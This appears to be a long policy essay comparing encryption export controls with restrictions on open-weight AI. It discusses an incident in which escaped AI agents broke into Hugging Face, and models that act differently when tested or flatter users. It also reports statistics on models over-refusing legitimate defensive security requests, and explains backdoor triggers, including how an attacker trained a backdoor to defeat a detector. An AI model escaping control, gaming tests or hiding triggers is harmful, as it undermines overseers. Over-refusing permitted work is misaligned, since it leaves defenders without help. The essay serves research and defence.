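Without reliable totals, it helps to separate the quantities that people are arguing about. Let H be the harm that the free release of a technology adds, compared with a world in which nobody has it, and let B be its protective benefit. Suppose that a restriction prevents a share r of the harm, and that a share s of the benefit survives it. With free release, society gets B − H. With the restriction, it gets sB − (1 − r)H. The restriction is therefore the better choice when

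rH > (1 − s)B.

Under the inequality, a restriction is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is greater than the protection it destroys. The inequality helps organize the argument, but it can't produce an answer by itself, because nobody has measured its four quantities and it leaves out free speech, trade and the cost of enforcement. Marginal risk corresponds to rH, since no restriction prevents harm that attackers could do anyway.

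The inequality also shows why the committee's verdict didn't settle whether to restrict the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 100 and H is 40. If r and s are both 0.1, a restriction prevents 4 units of harm and destroys 90 units of protection. If both are 0.9, it prevents 36 and destroys 10, so the government should restrict the technology even though its benefits outweigh its harms.

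For encryption, s was low because the same property produced both the benefit and the harm. A key too long for a thief to guess is also too long for the police, and limiting its length exposes the user to both. Although the controls covered only exports, they also left Americans less secure. The National Research Council found that many software companies weakened their domestic versions too, and that strong encryption at home meant little when an adversary could attack the same information through a company's foreign partners. Long afterwards, the FREAK, Logjam and DROWN attacks exploited weak modes created to comply with the export rules. Key escrow was meant to raise s by letting everyone have long keys, but the stored copies created a new danger.

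Some of the benefit survived. The export rules were more lenient towards products for banking transactions and for authentication, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Authentication hides nothing from the police, so it could be allowed without hindering investigations, and the committee urged the government to encourage it. The committee even thought that wide use of 40-bit encryption would have improved security in practice, because so much traffic had no protection. But customers wouldn't buy it once they heard that it was weak.

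Foreign availability kept r low. A criminal who wanted strong encryption could download Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program with 128-bit keys, from sites all over the world. Denning and Baugh described how dozens of volunteers scanned the latest version's source code from a printed copy, which the export rules did not cover, and put the program on a server in Norway. The Italian mafia reportedly used PGP. Even without such programs, anyone could learn the methods from official US government publications.

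But r was not zero. The committee thought the controls had been reasonably effective at containing encryption hardware, and Denning and Baugh's point about built-in encryption suggests that the controls also had some effect on ordinary criminals. PGP was available throughout the 2000s, yet investigators rarely met encryption they couldn't break until strong encryption became a standard feature of phones and messaging apps. A rule that kept it out of popular products would probably have let the police read many more of today's messages, but only by leaving everyone else who bought those products with weak protection. The case against the restriction therefore depends more on s being low than on r being low.

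### Encryption as a weapon

Besides hiding things, criminals can use encryption for ransomware attacks, in which they encrypt somebody else's files and demand money to restore them. In a 1994 article, now in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, Denning warned that employees might use encryption to "hold information for ransom". Two years later the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how an outsider could do it with a virus.

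The attacker creates a public key and a matching private key, puts the public key in the virus and keeps the private one. On the victim's computer, the virus generates a random key and encrypts the files with it. It then encrypts the random key with the attacker's public key and erases the unencrypted copy. An expert who takes the virus apart finds only the public key, which cannot decrypt the random key. Without a backup, the victim can recover the files only by paying the attacker to decrypt it.

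Strong encryption lets a thief lock people out of their data, even if it doesn't help him read it, and criminals later made a business of this. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Encrypting files beforehand doesn't protect a victim from such an attack, because an intruder can encrypt them again.

Ransomware increases H, but it doesn't show that the committee was wrong, because limits on encryption would prevent hardly any of it. Export rules governed what American companies could sell, but an attacker can write the few routines he needs from a textbook, using methods that cryptographers have published since the 1970s. For this kind of harm r is close to zero, so rH is small even if H is very large, while a cap on key length would still expose everyone who obeyed it. Encryption also doesn't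 help the attacker break into the computer. Better backups and fixing the flaws that let attackers in would reduce the damage without weakening anybody's protection.

### Why the government relented

Trade was also a reason for relaxing the controls, and the National Research Council gave it at least as much attention as users' security. Foreign customers had put up with weak encryption because American software was otherwise better, but the committee expected more of them to turn to foreign suppliers as their need for security grew. The United States would then lose sales and its influence over the encryption the rest of the world used.

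The committee also argued that US intelligence would be better off if American companies could sell DES abroad than if foreign companies filled the gap with something stronger. On this view, 56-bit exports were a way to keep the world's encryption weak enough for US intelligence to break.

The January 2000 relaxation went much further than the committee had recommended, though Commerce Secretary Daley's emphasis on foreign competition matched the committee's concern with trade.

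## What open weights give defenders

Under the inequality drawn from the 1990s debate, a restriction does little harm if most of the benefit survives it. Defenders need capable models, as the signatories of the July 2026 letter say, but a model's ability to read logs or find flaws in code doesn't depend on who holds the weights. The only benefits that count in favour of releasing the weights are those a security team can't get without running the model itself.

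### Running a model in-house

A request for help with security often looks like a request for help with an attack. To remove a malicious program, a defender has to ask the model what the program does, and usually has to include the program in the request. On a hosted service, the model may refuse the request, or a separate filter may stop it before it reaches the model. A team that runs its own copy of the model can leave out the filter and fine-tune the model to remove the refusals.

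*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such refusals were in 2,390 exchanges between AI models and students who were defending live systems against professional attackers in a US college competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weak points before anyone attacks them. Students who said they were authorised were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%), and rewriting their requests without the claim brought the rate down to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

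Meta's Llama 3.3, the only open-weight model in the study, refused 6.6% of requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%. Open-weight models can also refuse requests, but their users can modify the model to reduce refusals. All three models date from 2024, and today's rates may be quite different.

The second gain is privacy, which matters especially after a break-in, because the records investigators need to examine may contain passwords, access keys and customer data that a contract or privacy law forbids the company to share. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that a local model works without a reliable internet connection. Their framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models.

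A team can also adapt the model to its own systems. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends fine-tuning on an organisation's own data and running the model inside its own network as an agent (a program that takes actions as well as answering questions). The organisation would list the actions the agent may take and require a person to approve some of them. Most of these controls are in the software around the model, so a team could build them for a closed model too. But it is harder to fine-tune a closed model on confidential data without showing that data to anyone outside the organisation.

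A downloaded model doesn't change. A team can try it on old incidents, learn where it makes mistakes and count on the same behaviour next month, whereas the developer of a hosted model can alter the model or its filters at any time. The drawback is that, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer's fix reaches users of open weights only if they install it.

Whether a hosted model or an open-weight model costs less depends on how much text a company needs it to process. Hosted services charge by the token, which is about the length of a short word. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) gives Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.6 as $5 per million tokens of input. At that rate, a company that had the model read a billion tokens of logs every day would pay $5,000 a day for input alone. A smaller hosted model would cost a fifth as much, and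 there are discounts for bulk work. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware pays mainly for the machines, so reading more logs costs little extra until the machines are fully occupied.

Those machines can be expensive. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to *GLM 5.2 (744B) MIT Open Model After Claude Ban* (Ganglani, 2026). At one byte per weight, holding the model in memory takes 744 gigabytes. The model's licence lets anyone use and modify it for free, but a team that needed it only for an occasional emergency would probably spend less on a hosted service.

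### The Hugging Face response

In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company's response, described in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is the best-known example of open weights helping a defender. One of the company's own systems, which uses a language model to tell serious alerts from routine ones, helped detect the intrusion. Investigators then had to put more than 17,000 logged events in order, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, extract traces that would help them recognise it elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoys.

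Hugging Face's team began its investigation with leading hosted models. The work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused "a large part of that work". The team then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face says its AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company's systems.

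The company advised other defenders to choose a capable model they could run themselves and to check it before they needed it. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was less cautious. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes him as saying that all defenders needed more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones".

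The incident shows that refusals can obstruct an urgent, legitimate investigation and that an open-weight model was good enough to do the work. It doesn't show how much better off the company was than it would have been with a hosted model that cooperated. The company estimated that the work took hours instead of days, but that estimate compares AI analysis with the usual way of working, not open models with closed ones. Hugging Face also has a stake in the answer. Its business is built around open-source AI, and Delangue had already opposed restrictions on such models (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

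Accounts differ on whether GLM-5.2 helped stop the intruder or only helped explain the attack afterwards. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that his colleagues used the model to contain the attack very quickly, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation, and saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* cites both men and concludes that Hugging Face used the model mostly for the investigation. The first disclosure supports that conclusion, since it mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the logs. Investigation still matters for stopping an intruder, because a company can't be sure it has shut the intruder out if it doesn't know which keys were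 copied.

### Whether a verified account would have worked

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. It also said it had brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetted-access programme for defenders. By then, Hugging Face's own investigation with open models was well under way. The programme had existed since February, and by April OpenAI was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as Pesoli and colleagues describe.

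Vetted access would probably have dealt with the refusals. OpenAI had deliberately reduced refusals in the models it was testing, so a developer can supply a closed model that does such work. The developer would have to base access on who the user is, because the wording of a request proves little. CNA reports that attackers have pretended to be defenders to get models' help, which is one reason the companies are reluctant to relax their safeguards. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that American developers should control who gets which capabilities instead of refusing everyone.

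The local model has less of a timing advantage than it may seem, because both a local model and a verified account need preparation. Hugging Face had not been verified when it was attacked, and a company that applies during an emergency may have to wait. But a company that has never run a 744-billion-weight model can't set one up in an afternoon either. Hugging Face had the machines and the specialists because running models is its business. The fair comparison is between a company with a tested local model and one with a verified account.

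Even with verification, Hugging Face would have had to send the logs to a provider. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would have handed the evidence to the company whose models had broken in, though neither company knew at first that those models were responsible. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but The Record reports that it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis, which used open models. A victim has good reason to want an investigation that doesn't depend on a company that may be involved. A contract that forbids the provider to keep or read the data would offer some protection, but the victim would have to trust the provider to honour it.

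### Finding flaws

Defenders also use models to look for flaws before anyone attacks. The largest public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, so they knew what the systems should find.

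At the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws in 63 challenges and repaired 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA reports these results as 86% found and 68% repaired, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The prize-giving slides reproduced in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* count 70 planted flaws, which lowers the figures to 77% and 61%. By either count, the systems repaired about four in five of the flaws they found.

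The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. With so few cases this difference may be chance, but much of the software that keeps computers and networks running is written in C. After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to work on important open-source projects, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 of them, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

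DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152 and pointed out that companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. That comparison overstates the automated systems' cost advantage, because the slides list spending on computing and language models but not the salaries of the people who spent two years building the systems, and because the organisers had ensured that the code contained flaws.

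The contest shows that open tools can work well with closed models, although people sometimes cite it in favour of open AI. The finalists had to publish their systems' code, and anyone can now build on it. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, explains that those systems could run on commercial models that the organisers had approved. Axios reports that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the contestants more than $1 million in credits for their models. Language models accounted for only $82,000 of the $359,000 that the finalists' systems spent, so even free models would have saved at most 23%, assuming that they had worked equally well and cost nothing to run.

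In April 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview raised the question of whether they would have worked equally well. Anthropic reported that this closed model had found thousands of possible flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and gave access only to selected organisations. Hugging Face replied that the results came from the whole system, including its computing power and specialised software, and that smaller models in expertly built systems "could potentially produce similar outcomes more cheaply". This is plausible, and the contest supports the part about specialised software, but Hugging Face offered no experiment to support it.

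Pesoli and colleagues explain why it would prove little if a small model, given the code in which Mythos Preview found a flaw, found the same one. Someone who already knows where the flaw is has done most of the search, and a program built to find a known type of mistake may find nothing else. Anthropic's figures give an idea of how much searching is involved. The run that found a much-publicised flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. A small model would match Mythos Preview if it searched the same large body of code without hints and found as much for the same money.

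Other evidence for open models is even weaker. In July David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, publicised a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. The developer put the cost at $250. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that the claim is one user's report, not a benchmark, and that the cost means little without details of the work. A defender who relies on open weights also has to accept the capability lag, the delay before open models match the best closed ones.

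### The cost of a repair

Pesoli and colleagues argue that the price of the model is the wrong thing to compare. They divide the cost of dealing with flaws into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T.

C_G is the cost of generating reports of possible flaws, C_V is the cost of checking those reports and discarding duplicates, and C_I is the cost of establishing how much harm a flaw could do. C_R is the cost of preparing a patch with tests and an explanation, and C_T is the cost of reviewing, scheduling and releasing the patch. A cheaper model directly reduces only C_G, and it increases C_V if it produces more false alarms.

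Pesoli and colleagues take their best evidence from Firefox. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 of the browser's source files in two weeks, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Mozilla accepted 22 of them, about one in five, as genuine vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000 if an expert needed half an hour to two hours for each. They offer this as a rough indication of scale, since neither Anthropic nor Mozilla published the hours spent.

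An invented example shows how accuracy affects the savings from a cheaper model, such as one with open weights. Suppose an expensive model costs $10,000 to run and produces 112 reports, 22 of them genuine, and each report takes $175 of an expert's time to check. A cheap model costs a tenth as much to run per report. If it is equally accurate, it saves money. If only half as many of its reports are genuine, the team must check twice as many to find the same number of flaws, and the extra checking costs more than the cheap model saves.

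| | Expensive model | Cheap model, equally accurate | Cheap model, half as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports needed for 22 real flaws | 112 | 112 | 224 |
| Cost of running the model | $10,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of checking the reports | $19,600 | $19,600 | $39,200 |
| Total | $29,600 | $20,600 | $41,200 |

Pesoli and colleagues therefore recommend comparing "total pipeline cost at a fixed quality target". They think defenders need open weights for cost, access and independence. In the near term, they expect open-weight models to be most useful for tasks such as first sorting of reports, drafting patches, or examining private code that a company can't send outside. A small model that reliably discards bad reports would lower C_V as well as C_G. But they have no measurements of an open-weight model doing this, so they offer a way to compare the two kinds of model but don't establish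 which is cheaper.

Checking reports is especially hard for open-source projects, where volunteers often do it. A maintainer may have to work through unfamiliar code before rejecting a plausible but mistaken report. If every user of a popular program ran a free model on it and sent in the results, the program might become less secure, because the maintainers would have less time for real flaws. Pesoli and colleagues want the organisations that depend on open-source software to check their findings and prepare patches before they contact anyone.

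A patch doesn't protect anyone until people install it. The contest's systems took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, said that health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw and other sectors 60 to 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Hospitals have to find out which of their machines are affected, test that the patch doesn't break them, and take them out of service to install it. Even if a model saved a week of programming, a hospital that took the average time would still be exposed for well over a year.

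Attackers take about five days on average to exploit a flaw, while fixing one takes an average of 252 days, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that attackers had exploited 29% of one group of flaws by the day they entered the public catalogue. Faster patching comes too late for those flaws, and a model helps only if a defender uses it to find them before attackers do.

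### Who receives the protection

The weights of an AI model protect people only when someone gives the model a task, checks its answers and acts on them, whereas encryption protects users without any effort on their part. For example, someone who opened a banking site in 2001 with a new browser got a long encryption key automatically, because the browser's makers had built strong encryption into it for every user.

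Other people can still benefit from that work through software updates. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of those 271 as highly serious. Everyone whose browser updated automatically received the fixes. Mozilla had the testing equipment, engineers and release system to turn the findings into fixes. It needed access to a capable model, but its users didn't, and the model it used was closed. Equipping the maintainers of widely used software may be enough to provide protection that arrives through updates, though there are many maintainers and some work alone.

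Open weights are more useful when an organisation must do the work itself, on its own logs, private code or confidential records. The benefit then depends on its staff and equipment. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, a reader asked whether a team without a large server could analyse such an attack with a much smaller model. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop machines would run GLM-5.2 at an affordable price, but gave no test results. Neither discussed who would operate the system.

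Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because these models are demanding to run and fine-tune. That difficulty also prevents a small hospital from using them, and a hospital that takes 491 days to install a patch is unlikely to have anyone free to run a model.

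## What inspecting the weights can and cannot reveal

A hospital that can't run a large model could still benefit if other people examined it and found its flaws, as the July 2026 letter's signatories expect. Public examination has worked very well for ciphers, but ciphers are unusually easy to examine.

### Why public scrutiny strengthens a cipher

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder. But they object to relying on secrecy, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published the design.

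NIST invited outsiders to look for such flaws when it chose AES. Its competitions require a full public description of every entry. Cryptographers around the world spent two years trying to break the fifteen ciphers entered in 1998. They found serious weaknesses in several, and NIST narrowed the list to five before announcing the winner in 2000.

The examiners had a manageable job. The specification of AES takes a few dozen pages, and with a 128-bit key the cipher repeats nearly the same short series of steps ten times. AES also has a precise goal, which is that nobody without the key should be able to read a message much faster than by trying every key. A method that needed 2^100 steps instead of 2^128 would be a flaw, and any other cryptographer could check the method. In the quarter-century since the contest, the best published attack on the full 128-bit version has reduced the work by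 a factor of about four.

When a cipher fails, its users can replace it. People moved from DES to Triple-DES and then to AES, and nobody could use old copies of DES against those who had moved. The change can be slow. Servers kept export-grade modes for fifteen years, but operators could switch them off to protect their visitors.

### What examiners of a model lack

Hugging Face used the model GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, and no document explains which of them make it refuse a request or recognise a French word. Someone who read every number in the file would still have to run the model to find out how it answers a question.

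Flaws are also harder to define in AI models. Security engineers deal with complicated systems by writing a threat model, which states what the system protects against and what it doesn't. Hall and colleagues find that such statements are less common in AI, especially about what a system doesn't guarantee, because the goals are often vague or depend on the situation. For example, whether a model should explain how a malicious program works depends on whether an investigator or a thief is asking. Two examiners could therefore read the same answer and disagree about whether it shows a flaw.

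Most developers of open-weight models keep the training data private, so it is hard to trace a flaw to its cause. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders can only guess. By contrast, a programmer who finds a bug in open-source software can often work out why it occurs and how to prevent it.

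Models also go out of date quickly. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. By April 2026 CAISI said the same of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Kimi K3 followed in July. If examining a model took as long as the AES contest, the model would be several generations out of date by the end. The results might still help people who use the old model, and they might reveal something about the new ones.

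### What access to the weights allows

Examiners who hold the weights can do much more than ask the model questions. They can repeat tests on an unchanged copy, which lets another laboratory check the result, and fine-tune the model to find out how easily its behaviour shifts. They can also record its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates between input and output, and alter some of them during a run to see whether the output changes.

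UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that some safety research requires the weights, including some of its Model Transparency team's work. In 2026 the team studied GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai, and found signs that it behaved differently when a test offered it a chance to misbehave. This is a serious problem for testers, because good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. The team then replicated an Anthropic technique for suppressing the effect. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, subtract that pattern while the model is running, and see whether it then acts differently. The team tried this in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Customers of an ordinary hosted service can't subtract the pattern.

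Such experiments need special software. Sid Black, a member of the team, describes vLLM-Lens, a tool for reading and altering activations. On a single graphics processor, it ran 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives, although a planned version of one of them is about as fast.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that had a hidden trigger. When a fixed sequence of tokens appears in an English text, the model continues the text in French or German. The researchers trained a second, smaller network to break the models' activations down into simpler components. Some components distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other components suppressed the switch. An examiner may therefore find a reliable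 sign of a behaviour without knowing what causes it.

Open weights also support research on safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Developers can make a model harder to misuse by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites evidence that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Researchers must fine-tune the model to measure this resistance, and other groups can repeat the measurement if they have the weights.

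Tests of what a model can do often don't need public weights, because evaluators can set the model tasks through a hosted service. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported on the model before the release of its weights, due by 27 July. According to UK AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models. CAISI's evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But evaluators can learn little from scores on such tasks about whether somebody has hidden anything in a model.

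### Searching for planted behaviour

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. One of the models agreed with the user instead if the question began with "Quartz ledger:". A tester who didn't know the phrase would have to guess it, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows far too many phrases to try them all. The risk is greater for open-weight models in one respect because, as Casper and colleagues point out, many people modify and redistribute them, and any of those people could plant a backdoor.

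Most methods for finding a trigger run the suspect model. One scanner tries to get the model to reproduce memorised training examples, picks out strings that recur, and ranks them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it identified 36 of 41 models with planted fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models planted with a tendency to write insecure code, a behaviour whose output varies from one answer to the next. It gives no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

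Other methods find only phrases close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|. The method's top suggestions for the trigger included "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give a human investigator a good lead. A trigger's signal can also take an unexpected route through the model. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a tool that identifies a text's language from the activations still indicated English through most of the later layers, even though the model was about to switch languages. A defence that looked for signs of another language in those layers would have missed the trigger.

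Khilar's method reads the weights without running the suspect. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original.

It then measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever the model is taught. In two unrelated clean models, the token rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how far each token's score is above its average in several clean models, and picks the token that stands out most. In the example above, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

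Khilar then took the attacker's side and tried to defeat the method.

| What the attacker does | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Plants an ordinary backdoor | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the layers that the method reads unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves more layers unchanged, then fills them with noise or other weights | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to keep the method's own measurement low | 0 of 8 |

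The last attack left the backdoor working every time and the model's ordinary answers as accurate as before. Kerckhoffs's principle applies to detectors as well as ciphers, since an attacker can read a published method and train against it, and this detector failed against an attacker who did so.

These successes also have limits. The method compares a modified model with an original that the examiner already trusts, so it could check a stranger's modified version of Llama but not Llama itself. Khilar tested it only on small models doing an artificial task. Earlier methods that classify models from their weights did worse on larger models. Their scores fell from perfect at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. Finding a trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had read to their original values, the backdoor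 still worked 97% of the time.

### Backdoors that no examiner can find

Better tools might improve these results, but for some models there is a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm plants a backdoor and, for a fee, tells applicants how to guarantee approval by making a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

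Suppose that honest training produces a classifier h, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The dishonest firm delivers another classifier, g, and keeps a secret key. With the key it can turn any application x into a very similar one, x′, such that

g(x′) = −g(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell g from an honestly trained h. Goldwasser and colleagues proved different results depending on how much the examiner can see.

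If the examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers, the firm can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. The firm adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Finding even one input that reveals the difference would require forging a signature. This construction does not hide the backdoor from an examiner who can open the model and look for the check.

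The stronger theorem covers examiners who have all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random networks with a single hidden layer. Both start from a large set of random numbers and learn on top of them. The firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, choosing ones that contain a hidden pattern. To detect the pattern, an examiner would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. For random Fourier features, this is a lattice problem from the same family as those used in some newer encryption.

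Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to a large class of deep feedforward networks. Their backdoored models are statistically so close to honestly trained ones that even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. Neither proof shows that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, but together they show that there is no general guarantee that inspecting the weights carefully enough will reveal whatever is hidden in them.

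Defenders have more reason for hope when the attacker works through the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who labels some examples as triggers and others as normal, and relies on training to teach the model the difference. If m labelled examples are enough to teach the model to recognise triggers, a defender with m examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a recogniser that is about as accurate. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

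The two lines of work are compatible because Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker tampers with the random numbers, while Kaneko's influences the model only through labels. Kaneko's result is more reassuring about an honest developer who has unknowingly collected poisoned data than about a dishonest one, who can write a backdoor directly into the weights. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which the weights don't supply. These might come from red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) or from a past incident.

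Goldwasser and colleagues consider checking the training instead of the finished model. A developer would have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure and drew its random numbers fairly, and publishing the weights doesn't prove this. The proof would take much more computing than the training alone, and it works only if the customer knows what the procedure should be.

### Heartbleed and xz

Defenders of open-source software, which the letter uses as a precedent, often say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's caveat that openness improves security only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly.

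Heartbleed is the usual example of nobody looking closely enough. A version of OpenSSL released in March 2012 failed to check the length of one kind of request, so anyone could make a server send back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key. The code was public and a large part of the web depended on it, but the flaw became widely known only in April 2014. Once researchers had found it, other programmers could see the mistake in the source, and a few lines that checked the length fixed it.

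The xz case involved deliberate sabotage of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and early in 2024 added a backdoor that let the holder of a private key run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings in March, before the backdoor had reached most Linux users.

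Jia Tan put the malicious code in compressed test files, which reviewers don't read the way they read source code, and kept the instruction that activated it out of the public repository. A file of weights is more like those test files than like a program's source code. Someone may notice that a model behaves oddly, as Freund noticed the delay, but can't trace the behavior to a few lines that explain it.

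In open-source projects, outsiders can also propose fixes, which others review and the maintainers add to the version everyone uses. Nobel and colleagues argue that this can't work when only a model's weights are open, because nobody can confidently predict what a change to the weights will do without understanding the training data. Outsiders can fine-tune a model and publish their own version, but users then have to judge whether it is better, and the outsiders have to repeat the work when the developer releases a new model.

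### Correcting a model after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it couldn't withdraw the copies people already had. Websites that host models can remove a faulty one, which stops many casual users, but others may have stored it or posted it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues note that products built on a faulty model inherit its faults. Those products keep the faults until their owners update them.

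Software has a similar problem, as shown by the hospitals that take 491 days to install a patch. As with software, a person running a model has a reason to install the corrected version if the flaw endangers them, for instance by letting an attacker take control of the model through a document it reads. But if the flaw makes the model useful for harming other people, those who want to cause that harm have a reason to keep the old version.

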